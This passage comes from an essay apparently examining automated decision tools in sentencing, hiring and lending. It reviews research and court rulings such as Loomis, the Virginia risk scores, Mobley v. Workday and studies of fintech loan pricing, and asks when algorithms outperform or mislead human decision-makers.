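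An appeal court cannot rerun a hearing without the score, so it has to trust the judge's account of how the score affected the sentence, and the bail research gives reason to doubt such accounts. Judges could remedy this simply by writing down a provisional sentence and their reasons for it before opening the risk report. Both sides could then see any change.

### Old facts in a new number

The phrase "more complete information" suggests that the judge learns something new. But COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, which the judge already has.

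Suppose a judge reads about a man's 12 arrests and estimates a 60 per cent chance that he will reoffend, or odds of 3 to 2. She then sees a high score, treats it as separate evidence and doubles the odds to 3 to 1, which is 75 per cent. If the score came from the same 12 arrests, she has counted them twice. She should use whichever estimate weighs the arrests better, the formula's or her own, rather than combine the two.

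The Indiana Supreme Court saw no problem with overlap, because evidence at sentencing often repeats itself. That is a good reason to let the judge see the score, but it does not help her avoid double counting. (The interview for COMPAS may reveal facts that are not in the file, such as drug use, and those would be new information.)

### Testing the Loomis warnings

The Wisconsin court also required every report containing a COMPAS score to list the limits on its use and give five warnings:

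- The developer keeps the formula secret.
- Scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin. It also needs constant monitoring as populations change.
- The developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

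Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the warnings on 878 Americans who had jury experience. Participants decided whether to grant bail in past cases with known outcomes, drawn from a set of 50, and received a machine's prediction of reoffending. According to the summary published by Max Planck Law, the warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence in those estimates, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

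The results were much the same when Engel and Grgić-Hlača put the warnings in plain language and told participants how inaccurate the predictions were. It also didn't matter whether participants made a first decision before seeing the prediction, or whether the sample contained more violent crimes. Only a combination of feedback, payment for correct answers and strong graphical warnings clearly made people follow the advice less, but they became less willing to follow it when it was closer to the truth.

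The participants were not judges, and a warning can change someone's estimate of risk without changing a yes-or-no decision. If someone refuses bail whenever the risk is above 40 per cent, a warning that lowers her estimate from 70 to 60 per cent won't change her decision. A judge choosing a number of months might change the sentence in response to the same warning. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out an effect on sentences, but it gives courts no reason to rely on the warnings.

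The warnings also leave it unclear what a judge should do. They are the same in every case, so they cannot help her identify which scores are wrong. A judge who reads that some studies have raised questions about minority offenders' scores still does not know whether to lower a black defendant's score by one point, by three, or not at all. It would be more useful to tell her how many of every 100 local people with the same score were arrested again within two years. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. This would be better than a printed warning, provided judges did not reuse the same explanation in every case.

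### What happened in Virginia

When Virginia's legislature abolished parole in the 1990s, it asked the state's sentencing commission to study whether risk assessment could be used to divert a quarter of the lowest-risk property and drug offenders from prison. The commission developed a points score, and courts across the state began using it in 2002. If an offender's total was low, the judge received a recommendation for an alternative to prison but was free to ignore it.

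In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges responded to the scores, giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. The legislature had wanted fewer low-risk people in prison, but the tool came closer to shifting punishment from low-scoring to high-scoring defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In an earlier draft, they also reported that the tool had failed to reduce racial disparities and had put young defendants at a disadvantage.

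Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score, but judges have long been more lenient to young people because they consider them less blameworthy. Suppose a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same burglary, and their risks of reoffending are 50 and 20 per cent. The younger man's higher score is a reason to imprison him, but a judge concerned with blame might be more lenient to him. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were systematically lenient to young defendants despite their high risk.

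If judges had followed the scores completely, they would have had to give up this leniency. That might have prevented more crime, since age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but young defendants would have spent more time in prison. Stevenson and Doleac add that earlier research may have exaggerated judges' mistakes by treating this kind of mercy as bad prediction.

### How much should reoffending count?

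The Wisconsin court explained why a risk score is "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence. It listed four purposes of punishment: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution, and segregation (keeping the offender away from the public). COMPAS assesses treatment needs and the risk of reoffending, so it can help with rehabilitation and segregation. It doesn't measure how much punishment someone deserves for a crime.

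The law professor Jessica Eaglin objects that a score moves attention from what the person deserves to how his group behaves. Justice Abrahamson cited a similar concern from Eric Holder, who as US attorney general warned in 2014 against basing sentences on a defendant's education, socioeconomic background or neighbourhood.

Suppose 100 people have high risk scores, and 60 of them would reoffend within two years of release. If a court adds a year to each sentence because of the score, the 40 people who would not reoffend serve a total of 40 extra years. Anyone who believes that people should be punished only for what they have done will object to the other 60 years as well, because those people have not yet committed the crimes that the extra year is for.

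Defenders of scores reply that judges already guess at risk without them. The Wisconsin court also observed that decisions about treatment and supervision had often depended on a judge's intuition or an officer's standard practice. A judge who thinks "men with this record always come back" is also judging a person by his group, and nobody can check her estimate. If she will consider risk anyway, she may as well have a tested estimate.

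This is a good reply to the complaint about groups, but it doesn't answer the complaint about desert. Estimating risk more accurately doesn't justify giving it more weight, yet the experiments Green cites suggest that seeing a score can lead people to give it more weight.

A judge can limit the problem by first deciding what the crime deserves. If she concludes that any sentence from three to five years would be just, she can use the risk score to choose within that range, but never to go above five years. A legislature could be stricter and allow scores only to reduce a sentence or replace prison with supervision. People with high scores would still be worse off than people with low ones, but none would serve longer than they deserved.

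### Louisiana's parole score

A judge can disagree with a risk score when sentencing. Louisiana came closer to replacing the decision-maker in its parole system. In 2024 it abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after 1 August that year. For people already in prison, it made eligibility for parole depend on a low score from a computerised tool called TIGER.

In April 2025, ProPublica described the effect on Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who used a wheelchair. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences, and had learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing, prison officials told him he was no longer eligible because the tool rated his risk as moderate. According to ProPublica, the score was based on facts he could not change, such as his work history and his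 age at first arrest, and did not count what he had done in prison to rehabilitate himself.

The fourth premise fails here. A parole board could have considered how likely a nearly blind man of 70 was to return to crime, but the law prevented it from hearing him. If 30 in 100 people rated as moderate risks would reoffend, the rule also keeps the other 70 in prison, and the board can't try to work out which ones they are. The law removed much of the board's discretion to grant parole, but the board could still refuse it to prisoners whose low scores entitled them to a hearing.

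Legislators may have good reasons to distrust parole boards, whose decisions can depend on arbitrary factors such as the order in which they hear cases. But a state that wants consistency could presume release for people with low risk scores and still give everyone else a hearing.

### Which premises hold in these cases

The first premise is plausible in sentencing, since judges differ and guess about risk. The second is much less certain, because the validation studies that the Wisconsin court cited did not compare COMPAS with judges. Their findings about COMPAS itself were also mixed. A New York study found it satisfactory, but reviewers in California could not recommend it in 2007. A second California study, in 2010, found that the scale for general reoffending met the usual standard but the scale for violence did not. Justice Abrahamson cited another study in which a model using only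 sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests did as well as COMPAS.

Other sentencing tools vary just as much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a review of nine of them that found AUCs ranging from 0.42, worse than a coin toss, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS in 2012, but four years later nobody had completed a validation study on the state's own offenders.

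The third premise fails if the judge is deciding how much punishment someone deserves. It is more reasonable if she has already settled that and is choosing between prison and supervision, or deciding how closely to supervise the person. The fourth can hold as long as a judge or board is free to disagree with the score. As for the fifth, the dispute over COMPAS's fairness was already public when the Wisconsin court ruled, and the court responded with a warning instead of choosing a definition of fairness for the tool to meet.

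The sixth premise has the least support. Virginia's judges used their scores without clearly reducing reoffending, Dane County's judges made about as many mistakes with a score as without one, and the Loomis warnings did not help people tell good predictions from bad. A state that still wants to offer scores to its judges could begin by using them only as Virginia's legislature intended, to divert low-risk people from prison. It should give the scores to a random half of its courts and count how many people avoid prison and how many of them reoffend.

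## Automated screening in hiring

An employer can check its decisions more easily than a court can, because it sees how long its hires stay and often how well they work. It still doesn't learn how the people it rejects would have done. Researchers have also run much larger experiments on hiring than on sentencing, and the machine did better in several of them.

### The same application with a different name

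Advocates of automated hiring usually begin by pointing to discrimination by employers. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters report the experiment that the pymetrics researchers used for comparison. They sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American companies, applying for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county. Each vacancy received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one applicant with a distinctively black name and one with a distinctively white name.

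Employers contacted 24 per cent of the applicants within 30 days. A black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. A graduation date that implied an age over 40 lowered it by 0.6 points. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

About a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost to discrimination. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against black applicants, and expect no more than about one of them to be wrongly identified.

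This is strong evidence for the first premise, though it concerns replies to applications rather than job offers. The racial gap was also much smaller at companies that contacted applicants from a central office, which suggests a remedy that doesn't need a machine. This is only a correlation, but a company could test the remedy by moving initial screening from its branches to headquarters.

### Managers who overruled a job test

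*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied an online test at 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered questions about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and a formula rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

The firms introduced the test in different places at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed just over 25 per cent longer. Managers still made the hiring decisions, so this is an example of augmentation.

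They then looked at how often managers overruled the test, for example by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one in the same pool was not hired. Managers whose rate of exceptions was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time. If managers were making exceptions because they had noticed something the test missed, those who made the most exceptions should have hired better people.

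Managers sometimes passed over a green applicant and then hired that applicant in a later month. These green applicants stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4 per cent longer than yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The study did not randomly assign managers more or less freedom. Its data also don't include refused offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned him down would look as if he had overruled the test. However, the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely to have happened.

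The choice of outcome matters more. Hoffman and colleagues measured length of stay because the typical worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. This turnover was costly to the firms, and the test's vendor, which supplied the data, emphasises it in its marketing. Judged by length of stay, someone who leaves after two months for a better job counts as a bad hire.

For about a quarter of the workers, Hoffman and colleagues also had data on output per hour, which showed no clear relationship, positive or negative, with exceptions. A firm whose main problem is turnover therefore has good reason to limit overrides, but the case is weaker for firms hiring for complex work, where Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's private impressions may be worth more.

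### Choosing whom to interview

For skilled jobs, the first decision is usually which résumés to discard. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company rejected 95 per cent of applicants on their résumés, and one in ten of those it interviewed took a job there.

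Li and colleagues built two models. The first chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The second also favoured applicants whose chances were more uncertain, which Li and colleagues call exploration. Suppose this model predicts a 10 per cent chance for each of two applicants, but its data include hundreds of people like the first and very few like the second. The first applicant's true chance probably lies between 9 and 11 per cent, and the second's between 4 and 16. The model ranks people by the top of the range, so it picks the second applicant. If people like her then do badly in interviews, the range narrows and the model stops choosing them.

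| Who chose the interviewees | Interviewees hired | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants. Both models found far more people whom the company would hire, but one cut the black and Hispanic share of interviews by more than half and the other more than doubled it. So the fact that a product is a machine doesn't support a vendor's claim that it is fair or a critic's claim that it is unfair.

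These estimates come from old records, so the selective labels problem applies. Li and colleagues assumed that rejected applicants would have done as well as interviewed ones with similar résumés. That assumption is safer here than in bail cases, because the recruiters never met the applicants and had little information that the model lacked. The company also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and the applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. If recruiters had been spotting talent that the résumés didn't show, the strict recruiters' choices should have done better.

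The weaker point is that the models predict who will be hired, which means that the company's own interviewers voted for an applicant who then accepted. Li and colleagues cite research on elite firms where recruiters favoured applicants who shared their hobbies, such as squash. At such a firm, a model that predicted hiring would learn to pick squash players and would score very well by that measure. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a small group of employees, but in that group their models' scores appeared to track performance better than those of a model that imitated the recruiters.

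The best-known example of a biased screening model is Amazon's abandoned résumé tool, which learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "captain of women's crew team". Employers can now ask a general language model to rank résumés instead, and audits of such models have found different biases. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that three models favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of tests and usually favoured men. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, found that other models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications but scored black men lower. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so an employer has to test the version it is using.

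### Interviews conducted by a machine

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a system that interviews applicants by voice. Working with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, they randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice of the two. The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment.

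Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants whom the AI interviewed received offers 9.73 per cent of the time, compared with 8.70 per cent for the others. They were also 17 per cent more likely to be hired and still in the job a month later, mostly because more of them received offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6 per cent more likely to stay for the month.

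The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants didn't seem to mind it. Of those given a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI, and fewer of those it interviewed reported discrimination by sex (3.3 per cent, against 6 per cent with a human interviewer). But 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the system had technical trouble in another 7 per cent of interviews. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own.

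The firm itself measures a good hire by job starts and one-month retention. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of those hired did not decline. Jabarian disclosed that he took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he said the technology probably suits high-volume, structured jobs best.

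The result is harder to interpret because recruiters in the human group judged interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group judged interviews they had not conducted. Some of the gain may therefore come from having someone other than the interviewer judge the interview, which a firm could do with two people.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), first titled "Better Together", tested whether a report on an AI interview helps recruiters choose finalists for junior technical jobs. Some recruiters saw the report as well as the résumé, while others saw only the résumé and a score based on it. A hiring manager then interviewed all the finalists without knowing which group had chosen them. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46 per cent passed, compared with 29 per cent of the others.

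The difference is large but imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 percentage points. A second experiment found a difference of 20 points, which might have been due to chance. Two of the four authors have ties to the company that makes the interview system. The outcome is again a manager's opinion, and there is no record of how anyone performed in the job.

The employer also shifts some of the burden of screening onto applicants. Three-quarters of the people invited to the AI interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes, did not complete it. Aka and colleagues found signs that those who finished were looking harder for a job. But they also cite an experiment in which requiring applicants to record an interview for an AI to assess cut the number who continued by about half. The most qualified applicants and women were especially likely to drop out, a loss that an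 employer will not notice if it looks only at its finalists.

### How much of the gain needs a machine?

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions about the job, and the interviewer scores the answers against a written scale. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer chooses the questions during the conversation. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimated an average correlation with later job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. No other common selection method did better than structured interviews. An employer that relies on unstructured interviews can therefore improve its hiring a great deal by using a list of questions and a scoring sheet.

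In Aka and colleagues' study, some recruiters saw a report with the results of a structured interview, while the others had a résumé. That comparison shows the value of interviewing people, and a human interviewer asking the same questions might have produced much of the same gain. Jabarian and Henkel's experiment is a better test of what the AI adds, because its human and AI interviewers followed the same guide. The AI did produce a gain there, but it was fairly small.

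The best argument for using the machine is its lower cost. Aka and colleagues' system interviewed 1,108 people for four positions, which would have taken human interviewers between 550 and 740 hours. Few employers would spend that long on junior jobs. Most would first discard the majority of applicants based on their résumés, which can be misleading. In Aka and colleagues' second experiment, about a fifth of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill that they could not demonstrate. An employer with 5,000 applicants may well gain from a machine that can interview all of them, but an employer with 30 should try structured interviews first.

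### Recruiters who follow a biased recommendation

The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study ignored good advice too often, but people can also accept bad advice too readily. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified candidates for 16 kinds of job, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the recommendations were severely biased towards one group, participants favoured that group in up to 90 per cent of cases.

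The participants were not professional recruiters, and because the candidates were equally good, following a recommendation did not mean choosing a worse one. A recruiter might have resisted a recommendation to pass over a clearly better candidate. But when qualified candidates are closely matched, a small prejudice in the recommendations can decide who gets the job, and because of automation bias, an employer has little reason to expect its staff to correct it.

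Human review can also make a process look fairer without changing its results. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies in which applicants had a higher opinion of an organisation if a manager reviewed the AI's decision to reject them. We can't tell from their reactions whether the manager ever reversed a rejection.

The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa makes a related criticism in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (2020). She argues that treating bias in hiring software as a technical fault distracts from the employers who choose the criteria, and from a legal tradition that lets them use vague ones such as "cultural fit". Automation can hide the people who make these choices. Suppose a manager sets the software to reject anyone with an employment gap of six months or more. An applicant who took a year off for cancer treatment receives an automatic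 rejection email, and doesn't know that a person made the rule or whom to ask about it.

A written rule is still easier to find than a manager's habit, but only if someone can force the employer to disclose it. Applicants have rarely been able to do that, which is one reason a lawsuit in California has attracted so much attention.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a black man over 40 with a disability. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, and all of them rejected him. Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'* recounts that one rejection came at 1.30 on a weekend morning, which convinced him that no person had read his application. The hour is weak evidence, because a company can schedule its emails, and a simple filter can reject people without any AI. He sued Workday in 2023.

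His case relies mainly on disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Judge Rita Lin has made several important rulings:

- In July 2024 she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the rest proceed, on the theory that Workday could be acting as an agent of the employers.
- In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country, who can choose to join, as Holland & Knight (2025) explain.
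- In March 2026 she held that job applicants, and not only employees, may bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive reported.
- In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law, even from people who lived and applied elsewhere, because they alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, set out her reasoning.
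- In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claim, according to Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and the company denies that it does. A spokesperson told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that Workday's tools "don't make hiring decisions", that customers keep full control, and that the software considers only job qualifications.

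The first two points use the Better Together Argument as a legal defence, since they imply that the software cannot be to blame if a person decides. Judge Lin was not persuaded that this prevents a collective case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she said the applicants could use common evidence to show whether the system disadvantages people over 40, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations. This seems right. If a system recommends 50 of every 100 younger applicants and 40 of every 100 older ones, and recruiters read only the recommended files, they have full control over those files but never see the other 60 older applicants.

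The third point is also largely inconclusive. The applicants allege that Workday's tools used employment gaps and medical leave, which can be proxies for illness. They will need evidence from inside the system to prove this.

Private lawsuits like this one now matter more in the United States because federal agencies are less likely to bring such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agencies to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law.

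### What the new employment rules require

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, addresses the fifth premise. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that the tool is being used. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. It doesn't cover age or disability, so much of Mobley's complaint would fall outside it. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool finds good workers, so a program that picked applicants at random would do very well on the audit.

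Few employers appear to have complied. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because the law requires audits only for tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Employers thus have a reason to say that their recruiters make the decisions, because this lets them avoid the audit without showing that the recruiters change anything.

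Illinois and California rely more on ordinary discrimination law. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if the effect is to discriminate, even unintentionally, and has required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it. California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, confirm that discrimination law covers automated systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years, which should give investigators something to inspect. In both states, employers may use a machine but remain responsible for the results, and the rules don't presuppose that either argument is right.

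California's September 2026 ban on dismissals decided by AI alone rejects the Awful Human Argument as applied to dismissals, where a worker may have an explanation that no database contains. But the ban depends on the sixth premise, because it protects workers only if the reviewer is willing and able to refuse a dismissal. A manager who approves 200 dismissals in an afternoon gives them little protection. An employer that wants the review to be more than a formality should record what the manager read, whether she heard from the worker, and how often she disagreed with the machine.

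## Credit scoring and automated lending

Lending may be the best case for the Awful Human Argument. Some online lenders now approve loans and set interest rates without anyone reading the application. Lenders also find out fairly soon whether the borrowers they accept repay.

### From the loan officer to the score

For much of the twentieth century, an American who wanted a loan had to persuade a loan officer, who could consider the applicant's manner, marriage or race as well as debts and income. In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company, now called FICO, to sell lenders a scoring formula instead. It introduced a general-purpose score in 1989, based on lenders' reports to credit bureaus about what people owe and whether they pay on time. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee many American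 mortgages, encouraged lenders to use such scores, which soon became standard for home loans.

There is good evidence that automated scoring improved on loan officers' judgment. Liran Einav, Mark Jenkins and Jonathan Levin reported in *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending* (2013) that profits rose by roughly $1,000 per loan after a large car finance company adopted it. About half of the gain came from screening out risky borrowers and half from offering safer borrowers larger loans. Profits also varied less across dealerships, which suggests that the score made up for poor local judgment at some of them.

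Will Dobbie and three co-authors studied a British high-cost lender that assigned applications to its staff more or less at random. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), they found that the staff were biased against immigrants and older applicants, turning away some who would have been profitable in the long run. The bias disappeared when the researchers instead used the short-run measure by which the firm judged its staff. A rule based on machine predictions of long-run profit could have raised profits and removed the bias. But the firm had given its staff the wrong goal, so it could also have tried changing how it judged them.

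American law lets lenders use age as a predictive factor in a tested formula, but not in a loan officer's judgment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. Neither a formula nor an officer may use race or sex. A scoring system may use age only if it is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", and it may not count age against anyone who is 62 or older. To meet that standard, the developer must build the system from data on past applicants, validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically.

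### What repayment leaves out

Repayment is a clearer target for prediction than most. Lenders record it to the cent, and the record doesn't depend on where police patrol, as arrest records do, or on a manager's opinion, as performance ratings do. Repayment is also close to what the lender wants. Solove and Matsumi rightly list credit scoring among the decisions for which values besides accuracy are important, but accuracy matters more here than in sentencing, because a loan that someone can't repay usually harms the borrower as well as the lender.

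Repayment still isn't the same as profit, since a customer who repays everything in the first month earns the lender very little. It also doesn't show that the loan was good for the borrower, since someone who falls behind on the rent to keep up her loan payments counts as a success.

The selective labels problem also applies to lending, because a lender doesn't see whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Lenders often guess from similar borrowers, a practice called reject inference. Approving a small random sample of the applicants they would otherwise refuse would be more reliable.

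A lender decides both whether to lend and what to charge. If it rejected half of the qualified applicants from one group at random and charged the other half the same as everyone else, an audit of its prices would find nothing wrong. A study therefore has to examine both approvals and prices to show whether a lender treats applicants fairly.

### Charging different prices for the same risk

Researchers who compare interest rates have to separate discrimination from differences in risk. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) does this for mortgages by using the fees that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge. These companies take on the risk of default and charge lenders for it according to a published grid, based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. If two borrowers fall in the same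 square, the lender has no extra default risk to charge for, so a difference in their interest rates must have another cause.

Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than other borrowers with equivalent risk, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Bartlett and colleagues estimate the total cost at over $450 million a year. Their 2019 working paper of the same title gave $765 million, a figure that is now out of date. That paper put the gap at 7.9 basis points for loans to buy a house, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 mortgage.

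The study also compared traditional lenders with fintech lenders, which take applications online. On loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed, the gap was about the same for both. It was smaller at fintech lenders for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. So taking the loan officer out of the process helped some borrowers but did not remove the gap in the largest part of the market.

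Location can stand in for race in loan pricing too. If a system learns that people in certain places rarely compare offers, it can quote higher rates there, and many of the families quoted those rates may be black.

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found a different pattern at an American platform that approves and prices personal loans with no human involvement. They examined 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019 and compared the lender's profits across groups. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to each group should earn about the same return, and a group that earns the lender more is probably paying too much. Comparing default rates would have been misleading, because they can differ between groups under the same rule. If a lender accepts everyone with a default risk below 10 per cent, and most borrowers in one group have a risk of 2 per cent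 while most in another have a risk of 8 per cent, the second group will default more often.

Loans to black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent a year, compared with between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3 per cent and loans to women 9.1 per cent. Relative to their actual risk, black borrowers were therefore getting a good price and women a bad one. (This doesn't mean that black borrowers paid low rates. The platform rated them as riskier than average, though not by enough.)

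To find out why, Coots and colleagues built their own model from the platform's data, without race or sex. It underestimated the risk of black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. Adding race and sex corrected both errors, but would also have cut the approval rate for black applicants by 3 percentage points, raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points and increased the approval rate for women by 1.5 points. American law forbids lenders from using race and sex this way, so on this platform the ban appears to have helped black borrowers and hurt women.

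The improvement barely raised the usual measure of accuracy, the AUC (from 0.665 to 0.667). A lender that checked only the AUC would not have noticed that it was overcharging women.

The platform withheld its own risk score, so the study's rebuilt model is only an approximation, and the researchers had to infer race and sex from names and addresses. They also tested prices but not whether the platform refused the right people. Still, the two studies together are a good reason to distrust any general claim about which groups automated lending favours, so an auditor has to check each product.

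### Automation without prediction

The strongest evidence that automation widens access comes from loans that didn't require lenders to predict default. During the coronavirus pandemic, the American government guaranteed loans to small businesses through the Paycheck Protection Program. Private lenders chose which applications to process, but a formula fixed the size of each loan and the government covered any default. Lenders therefore couldn't justify rejecting a business as a bad risk.

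Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, estimated the business owner's race for 4.2 million of these loans. Black-owned businesses received 26.5 per cent of the loans from fintech lenders, which had automated the most, compared with 6.2 per cent of those from the four largest banks and 3.3 per cent of those from small banks. Fintech lenders made 17.4 per cent of all the loans but more than half of those to black-owned businesses.

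These lenders differed in other ways, so the researchers also looked at small banks that automated their processing partway through the programme. The share of loans going to black-owned businesses had been 4.4 per cent at these banks, and it rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate. The rise was still 4.3 points after they accounted for the size and location of the businesses.

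Cost is part of the explanation. For loans of up to $350,000, the government paid lenders 5 per cent of the amount, so a bank earned $750 for a $15,000 loan and $15,000 for a $300,000 one. A bank that processed applications by hand had good reason to start with the large loans, and black-owned businesses tended to need small ones. Lenders without branches could also reach places that banks had neglected.

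Prejudice probably explains some of the rest. An online marketplace sent about 280,000 applications to lenders almost at random. Black-owned businesses were as likely as others to get a loan from a fintech lender, but 3.9 percentage points less likely to get one from a conventional lender. Automation also made more difference in areas with higher measures of racial hostility.

This is unusually direct support for the first and fifth premises. However, the machine was mostly checking payroll documents and did not have to judge who would repay, so the study is not evidence for models that predict default. Speed also had a drawback. *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (2023), by John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Prateek Mahajan, found that signs of misreporting were concentrated at certain fintech lenders. A lender that cannot lose money on a loan has little reason to check the application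 closely. Howell and colleagues tested whether fraud could explain their racial results and found no evidence that it did.

### Who gains from a better model

When a lender replaces a simple model with machine learning, its predictions usually improve, but the benefits may be uneven. Suppose a simple model estimates that 200 borrowers each have a 10 per cent risk of default, and a better model separates them into 100 with a 5 per cent risk and 100 with a 15 per cent risk.

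| | Risk of 5% | Risk of 15% | Average, old model | Average, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 40 | 10% | 9% |
| Group B | 40 | 60 | 10% | 11% |

The new model is more accurate for both groups and does not use group membership as an input. The two groups used to pay the same average rate, but group B now pays more.

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, compared the two kinds of model on records of American mortgages and similarly found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In a simulated market, the new models widened the differences in interest rates both between groups and within them. The researchers considered whether the models were inferring borrowers' race from other facts, but attributed most of the effect to the models' greater flexibility in relating the permitted facts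 to default.

A lender can reasonably call this progress, because the 40 safe borrowers in group B had been paying for other people's defaults. The 60 riskier borrowers would see it differently, particularly if their risk is high because of low pay or past discrimination. The accuracy of the predictions doesn't settle which view is right. The study is also a simulation based on people who had already obtained mortgages, so it offers little evidence about applicants whom lenders refused.

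### People with thin files

Even a good model predicts default less accurately from a thin file, a credit record with few accounts or little history. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, showed that credit scores predict default 5 to 10 per cent less precisely for minority and low-income Americans. They call this imprecision noise, though it differs from the disagreement between judges that a noise audit measures. Most of it comes from the records rather than the choice of model, so more advanced software would do little to reduce it.

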